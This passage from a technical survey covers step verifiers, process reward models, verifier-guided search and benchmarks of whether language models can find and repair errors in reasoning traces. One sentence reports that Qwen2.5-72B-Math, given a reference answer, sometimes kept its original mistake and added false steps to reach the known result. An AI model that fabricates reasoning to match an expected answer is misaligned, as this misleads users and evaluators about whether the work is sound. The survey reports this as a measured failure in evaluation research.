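5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the current prefix if it is a complete trace, and start again if it isn't.

With exact values, the weights of the forward moves add up to the value of the current prefix, which is also the weight of the backward move. Each move is therefore equally likely to go forward or backward, even without any errors, so the walk takes on the order of $H^2$ moves to reach depth $H$.

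Stepping back lets the walk use information that arrives late. In the delayed-score example, the verifier can't help choose a bit, but its scores one level down show whether the choice was good. From the middle of the tree, the walk steps back, undoing the last bit, in 65% of its moves if that bit was 0 and in 41% if it was 1.

Errors at inner nodes need not distort the distribution over complete traces. We can give the branch leading to each prefix $p$ a width of $\pi(p)\hat V(p)$, where $\pi(p)$ is the model's probability of writing $p$ and $\hat V(p)$ is the verifier's score. Under the rules above, the walk chooses among the branches at a node in proportion to their widths, so in the long run it spends time at each node in proportion to the total width of the branches that meet there. A complete trace has only one branch, whose width depends on that trace's own probability and score. If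 the final scores are exact, the walk therefore visits complete traces in the correct proportions. When an inner prefix is overrated, the walk enters it more often but also backtracks from it more often.

Inner errors can still slow the walk, because it will rarely cross a prefix whose score is close to zero. The main theorem assumes that every inner score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value and that the final scores are exact. Then about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may stop partway down the tree and have to be repeated, which brings the total to around $H^3$. For 50 letters, $H^3$ is 125,000, compared with 640 million whole strings. A modified walk would need only about $H^2$ moves.

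A second theorem does not assume an exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average. Its weaker guarantee is that most correct traces keep at least a fraction of order $1/H$ of the probability they should have, so one can run VGB repeatedly and choose among its outputs with best-of-N.

This theorem averages over prefixes of correct traces, whereas ordinary training makes a verifier accurate on the traces the model usually writes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that accuracy on those usual traces isn't enough. On a hard problem, correct prefixes can be so rare that a verifier that is useless on all of them still has a tiny average error. A small absolute error isn't enough either. If the true value is one in a billion, a score of zero is almost exactly right but gives no guidance. So the problems where step values could help most, those where sampled traces almost never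 succeed, are probably also the hardest ones on which to train a verifier.

The experiments used small models and simple tasks. On the block task, VGB found passing strings faster than the forward-only sampler once the verifier had some training, and the advantage grew with string length. In another test, a small transformer had to complete sequences of nested brackets after an unusual opening. Two block-by-block methods did not match VGB's combination of accuracy and variety with a similar number of model queries.

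For Python test cases written by Qwen-2.5-0.5B, VGB reduced the error in the length distribution from 92.2 to 69.8, with no clear difference on two other measures. The gains mostly required extra computation. The experiments stopped each walk at the first complete trace to save time. This can bias the outputs, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

### How accurate the scores must be

VGB's moves have to happen one after another. Particle filtering, which copies promising prefixes and drops others, can extend many prefixes in parallel. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with $N$ prefixes its output is within a total variation distance of

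$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(1+D)}{N}}$$

of the target, where $D$ limits the mismatch between the prefixes that the verifier favours and those that exact values would favour. The number of prefixes needed thus grows with the square of the length, rather than exponentially. Particle filtering is still wasteful when the verifier is perfect. It then needs at least on the order of $\sqrt H$ prefixes, although the simple step-by-step sampler needs only one.

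*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) states the accuracy requirement in terms of Bellman error, which measures how far a prefix's score is from the average score of its continuations. A relative error of $\varepsilon$ per step can grow to a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^T$ over $T$ steps. Over 50 steps, 2% per step grows to a factor of 2.7, and 10% to a factor of 117. Zhu and Lu prove that an error of order $1/T$ reduces the computation needed for particle filtering from exponential to polynomial in $T$, and that it can remain exponential if the reward model isn't accurate enough. For irreversible pruning, the allowable error rate shrinks with the number of stages in the same way.

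It is less clear that these conditions explain results on real problems. Golowich and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N on MATH500, giving each method 32 samples and running it 100 times per problem. Particle filtering was more accurate on most problems. However, a PRM that was better by the theory's measure did not tend to give higher accuracy, and a larger mismatch often went with more correct answers. The theory did predict sampling error well in a controlled task, that of making a model with one prompt imitate the same model with another. It seems to explain how closely a sampler matches its target, but not why particle filtering solves more maths problems.

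### Filtering a beam by sampled frequency

In the beam search by He and colleagues, which ranks prefixes by the model's own probability, rare tokens can crowd out the correct trace. They therefore discard any next token whose share of the samples falls below a threshold before ranking. With this filter, the number of samples needed per prefix grows almost linearly in $C$, where $1/C$ is the lowest probability the model gives to any correct next token, whereas it can otherwise grow with the square of $C$.

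He and colleagues bound the search's regret, which is the expected gap between the reward of the best trace and that of the trace returned. For traces of $L$ tokens, $N$ samples per prefix and a beam of width $b$, the regret is at most

$$\underbrace{L e^{-N/(2CL^2)}}_{\text{filtering}}+\underbrace{\frac{2C}{b}e^{-\kappa^2N/(48C)}}_{\text{pruning}}+\underbrace{\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\sqrt{\bar C\,\epsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}}_{\text{reward model}}.$$

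The filtering term covers the risk of discarding a correct token because it appeared too rarely in the samples. The pruning term covers the risk that competing prefixes displace the correct one from the beam, and $\kappa$ measures how much more probable the correct prefix is than its competitors. More samples shrink both terms, and a wider beam also shrinks the pruning term.

Neither reduces the reward-model term, which concerns the final choice among complete traces. In this term, $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the best trace, and $\epsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is its mean squared error on ordinary traces. The factor $\bar C$ is one over the probability that the model writes the best trace in a single attempt, so it can grow exponentially with length. If each of 20 tokens is right 80% of the time, $\bar C$ is about 87. A mean squared error of 0.01 then makes this term about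 1.9, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because regret can't exceed 1. He and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows with $\sqrt{\bar C\,\epsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$. Filtering therefore reduces the computation needed for search on long problems but doesn't make it easier to choose among the finished traces.

The condition on $\kappa$ limits the result further. The correct prefix must be more probable than even a rival that differs only in its last token, so the correct token must be the most probable one at every step. Greedy decoding would then produce the correct trace in a single attempt. The filter is more useful when the units are whole written steps, because there are too many possible steps to list them all and pick the most probable one.

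In simulations, the filtered search had its largest advantage over best-of-N and majority vote when a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time. The advantage narrowed as that rate rose to 30%.

### Keeping failed attempts in context

Models trained to reason at length often make several attempts within one trace, with the earlier failures still in context. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this process.

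1. Write a complete attempt, starting either from scratch or from an earlier prefix.
2. Stop if it is correct.
3. Otherwise, reflect on the attempt and mark one step as wrong.
4. Multiply the odds of taking that step from the same prefix by $e^{-\eta}$, and try again with the whole history in context.

The number of attempts needed depends on which step the reflection marks. Marking the earliest wrong step counts against every trace that continues from it, whereas marking the last step counts against very few. Suppose a problem has $n$ steps with at most $W$ options at each, and the model gives a correct next step a probability of at least $\gamma$. Once the same mistake has occurred $m$ times, reflection finds the earliest wrong step with probability at least $r$. Wolf and colleagues prove that the process then succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ within

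$$\tilde O\!\left(nWm+\frac{nW}{r\eta}\log\frac1\gamma+\frac{1}{r^2}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in $n$, while the number of independent attempts needed can be exponential. The reflection needn't be very reliable either, because a small $r$ only increases the number of attempts.

If reflection marks errors only in the second half of a trace until none are left there, the gain disappears. The chance of a correct first step then stays the same for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is more than 33 million for a 50-step problem. Reflection that is at most a few steps late does less harm, because the slowdown grows exponentially with the delay but not with the length of the trace.

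The process can also tolerate some marks against correct steps, though the harm grows in proportion to how often each correct step is wrongly marked. Wrong rejections did serious harm in Phua and colleagues' 3-SAT tests because they permanently closed off a path, whereas a mark here only makes a step less likely. Praising a step is riskier, because if the step is wrong, raising its odds always lowers the chance of success on the next attempt.

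Reflection has an advantage over scoring prefixes during a search because it comes after a complete attempt and can use later contradictions. But the theorem assumes that something reliably detects when an attempt is correct, and that the model never resumes from a prefix that follows a marked step. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models do return to invalid prefixes, and that the resulting loops account for many of their failures. When they tested Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic chains and equations with one inserted error, it sometimes found the exact step and sometimes pointed to a later one, but these tasks are much easier than finding the flaw in a long proof.

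### Learning from outcomes instead of step labels

Verifiers and reasoning models also have to learn from data, and step labels are expensive. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares how much data reinforcement learning needs with a label for each step and with only the total reward of each trace. The paper considers offline training, where the data is fixed in advance, and converts outcome labels into step labels.

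1. Split the traces into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in a trace add up to its known total.
3. Use the fitted rewards to label the steps in the second half.
4. Train on those labels with any method that needs step rewards.

For $|\mathcal D|$ traces of $H$ steps, the conversion adds an error of at most order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}},$$

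where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which a trained policy could visit some state and take some action there more often than the policy that collected the data. Standard methods that learn from step labels depend on the same coefficient. Learning from outcomes is therefore statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

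This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out, with one step too high and another too low. The proof relies on different traces passing through the same state. If the errors before that state varied from trace to trace, the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. But in a language model, the state is usually the entire prefix, which has only one possible history. Jia and colleagues note that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then essentially becomes a comparison of whole traces, and Rohatgi and colleagues that it is typically impractically large. Step labels and outcome labels still come out equal, but the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a language model needs.

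Jia and colleagues also show that the choice of step reward matters in training. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected outcome preserves the best policy, because the changes along a trace add up to its final result minus a constant. Rewarding each step by the expected outcome itself can favour traces that spend more steps in promising positions. They construct a case where the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. A search that ranks prefixes only by their latest score avoids this problem because it doesn't add up scores across steps.

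These results concern training and don't settle how to search at inference. They suggest that a developer could train a step verifier without paying people to label steps, as Math-Shepherd did by sampling continuations. But they don't imply that judging whole traces is as efficient as judging steps once the verifier exists. In the letter task, a perfect step verifier reduces the work from 640 million strings to 75 letters, whichever kind of label it was trained on. The results also don't show that step-guided search is safe, because a verifier trained on plenty of data can still make errors, and a search that can't undo steps compounds them.

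## Tests of whether models can find and repair their own errors

Only experiments can show whether step judgements are as accurate as the theory requires. In the simplest experiments, which involve no search, researchers give a model a finished solution, often its own, and ask it to find the first mistake or write a better answer.

### Early experiments on self-correction

*Self-Refine*, in which one model writes, criticises and revises its own drafts, made self-correction look promising in 2023. On CommonGen-Hard, where a model must write a text using a given set of concepts, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0.

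Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the feedback prompt contained fuller task instructions than the first prompt. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Earlier studies of reasoning had reported large gains from revision, but the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

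| Model and task | First answer | After two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The gains in the last column don't require much skill at self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that switched to a random untried option whenever it was wrong would fix half of its errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

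GPT-4's high first score also explains its drop in accuracy on GSM8K. It answered 95.5% of the 200 test questions correctly on the first try, so it had only nine wrong answers to fix and could make any of the other 191 wrong by changing them.

Revision also uses extra model calls, which could instead generate more samples. Huang and colleagues compared majority vote with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. When each method used nine responses, the debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems and majority vote solved 88.2%.

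Puzzles and planning problems allow a cleaner comparison, because a program can check an answer exactly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning. Performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and improved considerably when an exact checker judged them instead. Most of the improvement remained when GPT-4 was told only to try again, without an explanation of what was wrong. The checker helped mainly by recognising correct answers, much as a perfect verifier does in best-of-N.

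### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't notice a mistake or because it can't fix one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first mistake in traces from four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked most of the traces from the fifth.

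GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. It got this score when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. When it saw the whole trace at once and had to name the step with the mistake, it scored 39.8%. When it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, it scored 90.7% on object tracking but only 10.3% on logical deduction.

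To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, sampling up to eight times to get a different one, then continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so part of the benefit came from trying again.

Repair also spoiled some right answers, since a trace can reach the right answer despite a mistake along the way. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy before correction, $r$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $d$ the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

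$$a(1-d)+(1-a)r,$$

which is an improvement only if $a<r/(r+d)$. For object tracking, $r$ was 0.44 and $d$ was 0.067, so correction helps a model whose first answers are right less than about 87% of the time. The same rates would raise a model from 50% to 68.6% and lower another from 99% to 92.8%. The estimate of $d$ is rough, because it comes from three spoiled answers out of 45. But the formula explains why a correction method that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

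Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable information about where the error was. Backtracking was worthwhile on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small classifier, tested on each task after training on the others, was right between 6% and 38% of the time. This was better than prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but well below the accuracy needed.

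### Benchmarks for the first wrong step

Researchers have since built larger tests around the same question. ProcessBench contains model-written solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The usual score combines the share of wrong solutions in which the judge names the right step, $A_{\text{err}}$, with the share of correct solutions that it accepts, $A_{\text{ok}}$:

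$$F_1=\frac{2A_{\text{err}}A_{\text{ok}}}{A_{\text{err}}+A_{\text{ok}}}.$$

A judge that accepts everything scores zero. One that locates 20% of the errors and accepts 95% of the correct solutions scores only 33%.

Random guessing finds more errors than one might expect because solutions are short. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best guess based on position alone located about 19% to 23% of the errors in ProcessBench's wrong solutions. Two small models used as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, located between 32% and 52%.

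Scores on ProcessBench vary widely. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) list average scores of 31.5 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Their own verifier, GPRM-14B, scored 75.8. General models that reason at length can therefore outperform verifiers built for this task.

Labels also matter when developers train a verifier. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels and the best overall score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level supervision. However, in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a verifier trained without step labels scored 8 to 14 points higher than a language model prompted to act as a judge.

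PRMBench tests judgments of every step in a solution, not only the first wrong one. A language model created the flawed solutions by inserting mistakes into correct ones. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report scores of 68.8 for o1-mini, 70.3 for an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and 74.6 for GPRM-14B. The inserted mistakes may differ from those models make when trying to solve a problem.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with naturally occurring mistakes. It contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Most of the problems call for a proof or another open-ended answer. A step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier error or on a claim that the solution hasn't justified.

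The table gives scores for six of the 29 judges on two tasks: deciding whether every step of a solution is correct, and identifying the first wrong step.

| Judge | Whole solution | First wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

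Every judge was better at recognising that a solution was flawed than at locating the flaw. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a location that is off by one step. Still, choosing among complete traces requires only recognising which solutions are flawed.

Weak judges mostly failed by accepting almost everything. On the first-error task, Llama-3.3-70B's two accuracies averaged 49.4% but its $F_1$ was only 2.5%, which implies that it got about 98% of one kind of solution right and about 1% of the other. The 1% is almost certainly its accuracy at locating errors, given how Pandit and colleagues describe the weak judges.

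Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. The problems were harder, the solutions came from stronger models and the marking was stricter, so it's hard to say which change lowered the score most.

Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores probably understate what the best judges can now do. Some evidence comes from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark with 350 problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42%. AI can therefore help find mistakes that experts missed, although we can't tell from these two figures how many of the flags were false alarms.

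### Missing an error with the solution in view

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models can find mistakes in a solution when given a correct one to compare it against. They tested six models from 2024 on two sets of wrong solutions. The solutions averaged about six steps in the set covering grade-school problems and about 13 in the set covering harder problems.

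GPT-4o located the first wrong step in 54.5% of the easier set and 39.3% of the harder set without the reference solution, and in 63.6% and 43.7% with it. The reference solution helped less than one might expect. Random guessing scored 18.3% and 9.5%, so the paper's title overstates the failure.

A correct solution often takes a different route from the faulty one, which makes the two hard to compare line by line. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore asked each model to correct the faulty solution while keeping its approach, and then to use the corrected version as the reference. GPT-4o's score on the harder set rose to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 405B gained more, rising from 24.1% with no reference to 39.5% with the original reference and 47.9% with the adapted one.

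On the easier set, the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers had tuned to solve problems, fell from 45.0% to 30.4% with the reference and to 19.1% with its own adapted version. In some cases it left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. Across the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's attempt.

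### Errors that become visible later

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a solution had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. Such a mistake can look reasonable until its consequences appear. For example, if a trace treats a weekly price as a monthly one, the next few calculations may all follow correctly from the misreading, and the error may become apparent only when the total is implausibly small.

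In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a method to trace such errors to their source. A conventional checker tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Their method also tests whether the step properly supports the one after it. If the two results conflict, the method examines that part of the trace in finer detail. It then considers up to five candidate sources, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.

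On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B located 76.8% of errors with this method, up from 71.0% with an ordinary forward check. But it accepted 90.7% of correct solutions, down from 97.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model in the comparison, located 80.7% of errors, a rise of only one percentage point from 79.7%, and its acceptance of correct solutions stayed at 95.3%.

The method helped more when errors could carry through more steps. In an arithmetic task of adjustable length, Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly lower with the method than with the forward check on the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%), but higher on the longest (56.5% against 46.6%). On medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of the errors, up from 27.6%, but accepted 71.1% of the correct traces, down from 81.8%.

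GPRM, the verifier by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, also reads the steps that follow the one it is judging. In one of their tests, a version without access to later steps located the error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. With access to later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. They attribute much of the difference to exploratory steps that look wrong until later steps use them.

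Later steps are hard to use for judging a step during a search, because they don't exist yet. GPRM has to complete each candidate before it can judge the next step, which uses up much of the computation that early pruning was supposed to save. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a gain of 5.6 points in a greedy search over eight candidates, but their method has to generate those completions, whereas best-of-N already has the complete traces.

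### Strict and lenient judges

A step judge can err by passing a bad step or rejecting a good one. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's general readiness to reject steps, which they call its strictness, affects the trade-off between these errors.

On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode located 12.8% of the errors and accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions. When prompted to be more critical, it located 18.0% of the errors and accepted 78.6% of the correct solutions. Its $F_1$ score rose from 22.4 to 29.1, so the stricter judge ranks higher on this benchmark.

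A search that discards every rejected prefix might work better with the ordinary prompt, which is more lenient. The solutions average about nine steps. If false rejections are equally likely at every step, the two acceptance rates imply that the judge rejects about 0.7% of good steps with the ordinary prompt and 2.6% with the critical one. A correct 30-step solution would then survive 82% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 46% with the critical one.

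Checking more often has a similar effect, because each additional check is another chance to flag a correct step as a mistake. Tyen and colleagues found that models accepted considerably fewer mistake-free traces when they reasoned about every step separately than when they gave a single verdict on the whole trace.

Accepting a bad step wastes computation and can push a better prefix out of the beam, but the judge evaluates the prefix again after the next step and may then reject it. In Phua and colleagues' 3-SAT experiments, missed dead ends only slowed the solver down.

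How strict a judge should be therefore depends on when it acts. It should usually be lenient when pruning prefixes, because a search without backtracking can't recover what it deletes. A judge choosing among complete traces can be strict, because rejecting one correct trace does little harm if the sample contains others, whereas accepting a wrong one can decide the final answer.

Strictness matters less to a beam search, which only ranks prefixes, unless the judge is harsher on some kinds of step than on others.

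Zhou, Zhou and colleagues also adjusted how strictly a model judges steps by changing its internal activations. They recorded Qwen3-8B's activations just before it discussed a faulty step. They then took the average for cases where the model went on to reject the step and subtracted the average for cases where it accepted the step. Adding this difference to the activations on new problems cut missed errors by as much as a third on the MATH part of ProcessBench. A second adjustment, based on correct solutions, cut false rejections by up to 56.5%. The model's verdict may therefore be partly determined before it writes its reasons.

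Applying the same adjustment everywhere reduced one kind of error but increased the other. To reduce both, the researchers trained a small classifier to estimate whether the whole solution was correct, and used its estimate to make the judge stricter or more lenient. With FARE-20B, a model trained as an evaluator, the share of Hard2Verify errors located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 76.2% to 81.0%. But the classifier reads the complete solution, which isn't available when a search prunes partial ones.

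Repeating the judgement reduced false alarms but barely helped the model locate errors. When Qwen3-8B judged each solution eight times and took a majority vote, it accepted 92.1% of correct solutions instead of 78.6%, while the share of errors it located rose from 18.0% to 18.8%. Most of its false alarms were apparently random, but it missed the same errors repeatedly.

### When self-correction works

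Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that Huang and colleagues' prompt encouraged models to change their answers, because telling a model to find problems suggests that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field, but changed its answer to a tropical forest after looking for problems.

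They replaced the prompt to look for problems with a neutral request to verify the answer and set the temperature to zero. Across six sets of questions, GPT-4 averaged 89.1% before revision, 80.5% after looking for problems and 89.7% after the neutral request. Llama 3.1 averaged 73.8%, 62.1% and 74.8%, respectively.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues also tried a fairly neutral prompt with GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds of revision. A neutral prompt removes most of the harm from revision, but the gains in Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues' main comparison are about one point or less, and revision uses several times as many model calls.

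They report larger gains for some Qwen2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. However, the 3-billion version scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the larger model had probably handled the first prompt badly. Its second attempt may have fixed that problem rather than errors in its reasoning.

In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested correction methods on newer models and harder problems. They used 170 competition problems and seven settings of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5.4-mini without its thinking mode gained the most, rising from 22.9% to 39.4%.

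By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in thinking mode fell from 88.8% to 83.5%. Most of its initial answers were already right, as GPT-4's were on GSM8K, so revision could spoil more answers than it could repair.

BiVerify combines two checks. One substitutes the final answer back into the problem's conditions, and the other reviews the solution's main claims in order. Both can use programs for exact algebra and arithmetic. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or the checking procedure. It accepts an answer only after the same solution passes both checks.

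This raised average accuracy to 65.7%. It corrected 261 of the initially wrong answers, about 40%, and made 22 of the right ones wrong, about 4%. By the formula above, rates like these raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 91%. Checking the reasoning alone reached 61.4%, and checking the answer alone reached 54.4%. Step-by-step criticism can be useful when it has reliable tools and a complete solution to check.

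The comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation each method uses. Turning on thinking mode, which lets the model reason for longer, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8%, while BiVerify raised it to 71.2% without thinking mode. Choosing an answer by agreement among three sampled solutions gave an average accuracy of 43.6%, slightly below that of the models' first attempts.

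Models can also correct themselves within a single response without being asked. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then inserted an error, such as a shifted decimal point or a different operation, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it.

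| Model | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, inserted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. QwQ recovered more often than Llama 3.3 despite being less than half its size, which suggests that the training matters. But QwQ's skill was fragile, since it solved only 24.0% of the problems when it continued from a beginning that another model had written, while R1 still solved 87.0%.

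Ordinary models also sometimes corrected themselves. In one solution, Llama 3.3 used an overtime rate of 1.5 when the problem gave 1.2, then identified the error and recalculated. Silver and colleagues caution that the inserted errors probably differ from the ones a model would make itself, which may make recovery artificially easy.

This experiment changed several things at once. The model didn't have to decide whether to abandon a finished answer, and no prompt hinted that something was wrong. There was always an error to find, so the test can't measure how often the same checking would introduce errors into correct work. The results are therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that older models revised finished answers badly.

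### From a fixed test to a search

The results for planted errors also show that a judge can find the first mistake without knowing whether to discard the prefix. A perfect first-error judge would flag the same kind of slip in R1's work and in Command R7B's, but the slip lowered the chance of success on GSM8K by only 7 points for R1, compared with 77 for Command R7B. Discarding the prefix would be sensible for Command R7B, but for R1 it would usually throw away a solution that was going to succeed.

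A first-error benchmark also tests the judge on solutions collected beforehand, whereas a search generates new candidates and keeps the ones the judge rates highly, so it selects for the judge's mistakes. A judge that catches 95% of bad steps would be excellent on any of these benchmarks. But if a search gives it one good continuation and 15 bad ones, at least one bad step will get through 54% of the time, assuming independent errors. The surviving prefixes are then the ones whose flaws this judge is worst at detecting, and it will probably miss many of them again at the next step, as Qwen3-8B did when it judged the same solutions eight times.

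## Measurements of how much one step changes the chance of success

A step judge has to predict how much a candidate step raises or lowers the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Researchers can measure this effect directly because a language model can restart from the same prefix any number of times.

### Estimating recoverability

To estimate the recoverability of a prefix, researchers use problems with known answers.

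1. Cut a trace after some step.
2. Have the model write $W$ continuations, or rollouts, from there to a final answer.
3. Take the share of correct answers as the estimate of $q$.
4. Do the same one step later. The difference is the estimated effect of that step.

The estimate has a variance of $q(1-q)/W$, which is largest when $q$ is one half, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes. With 16 rollouts, the standard error is then 0.125. The difference between two such estimates, one for each prefix, has a standard error of about 0.18 because it contains the errors of both. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%.

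Recoverability depends on the model, so *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures it separately for each student model by giving the student the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace could be enough for a weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed.

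### Rollouts as training labels

Rollouts also provide step labels for training PRMs without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each prefix eight times. A hard label marks the last step of the prefix as good if any completion reaches the right answer, while a soft label is the share of completions that do. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

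They checked the method against their own labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell when they sampled more completions. This is because a hard label marks a step as correct if any completion succeeds, so a wrong step is more likely to be marked correct when there are more completions. If the model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 19% with four completions and 96% with 64.

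Hard labels can also mark correct steps as wrong. If the model solves a difficult problem from a correct prefix only 5% of the time, eight completions will all fail 66% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on three kinds of step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions had an average $F_1$ of 40.1. Labelling the same solutions with a language model raised the score to 46.5, and training on about 264,000 human-labelled samples gave 56.5.

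The rollout-trained PRM did worst on hard problems. It accepted 91.2% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 54.4% of correct solutions to olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on the language model's labels accepted 95.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. Completions often fail on hard problems even when they start from correct prefixes, so rollout labels could have trained the PRM to mark correct steps as wrong when the problem is hard.

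Rollout labels can also miss bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

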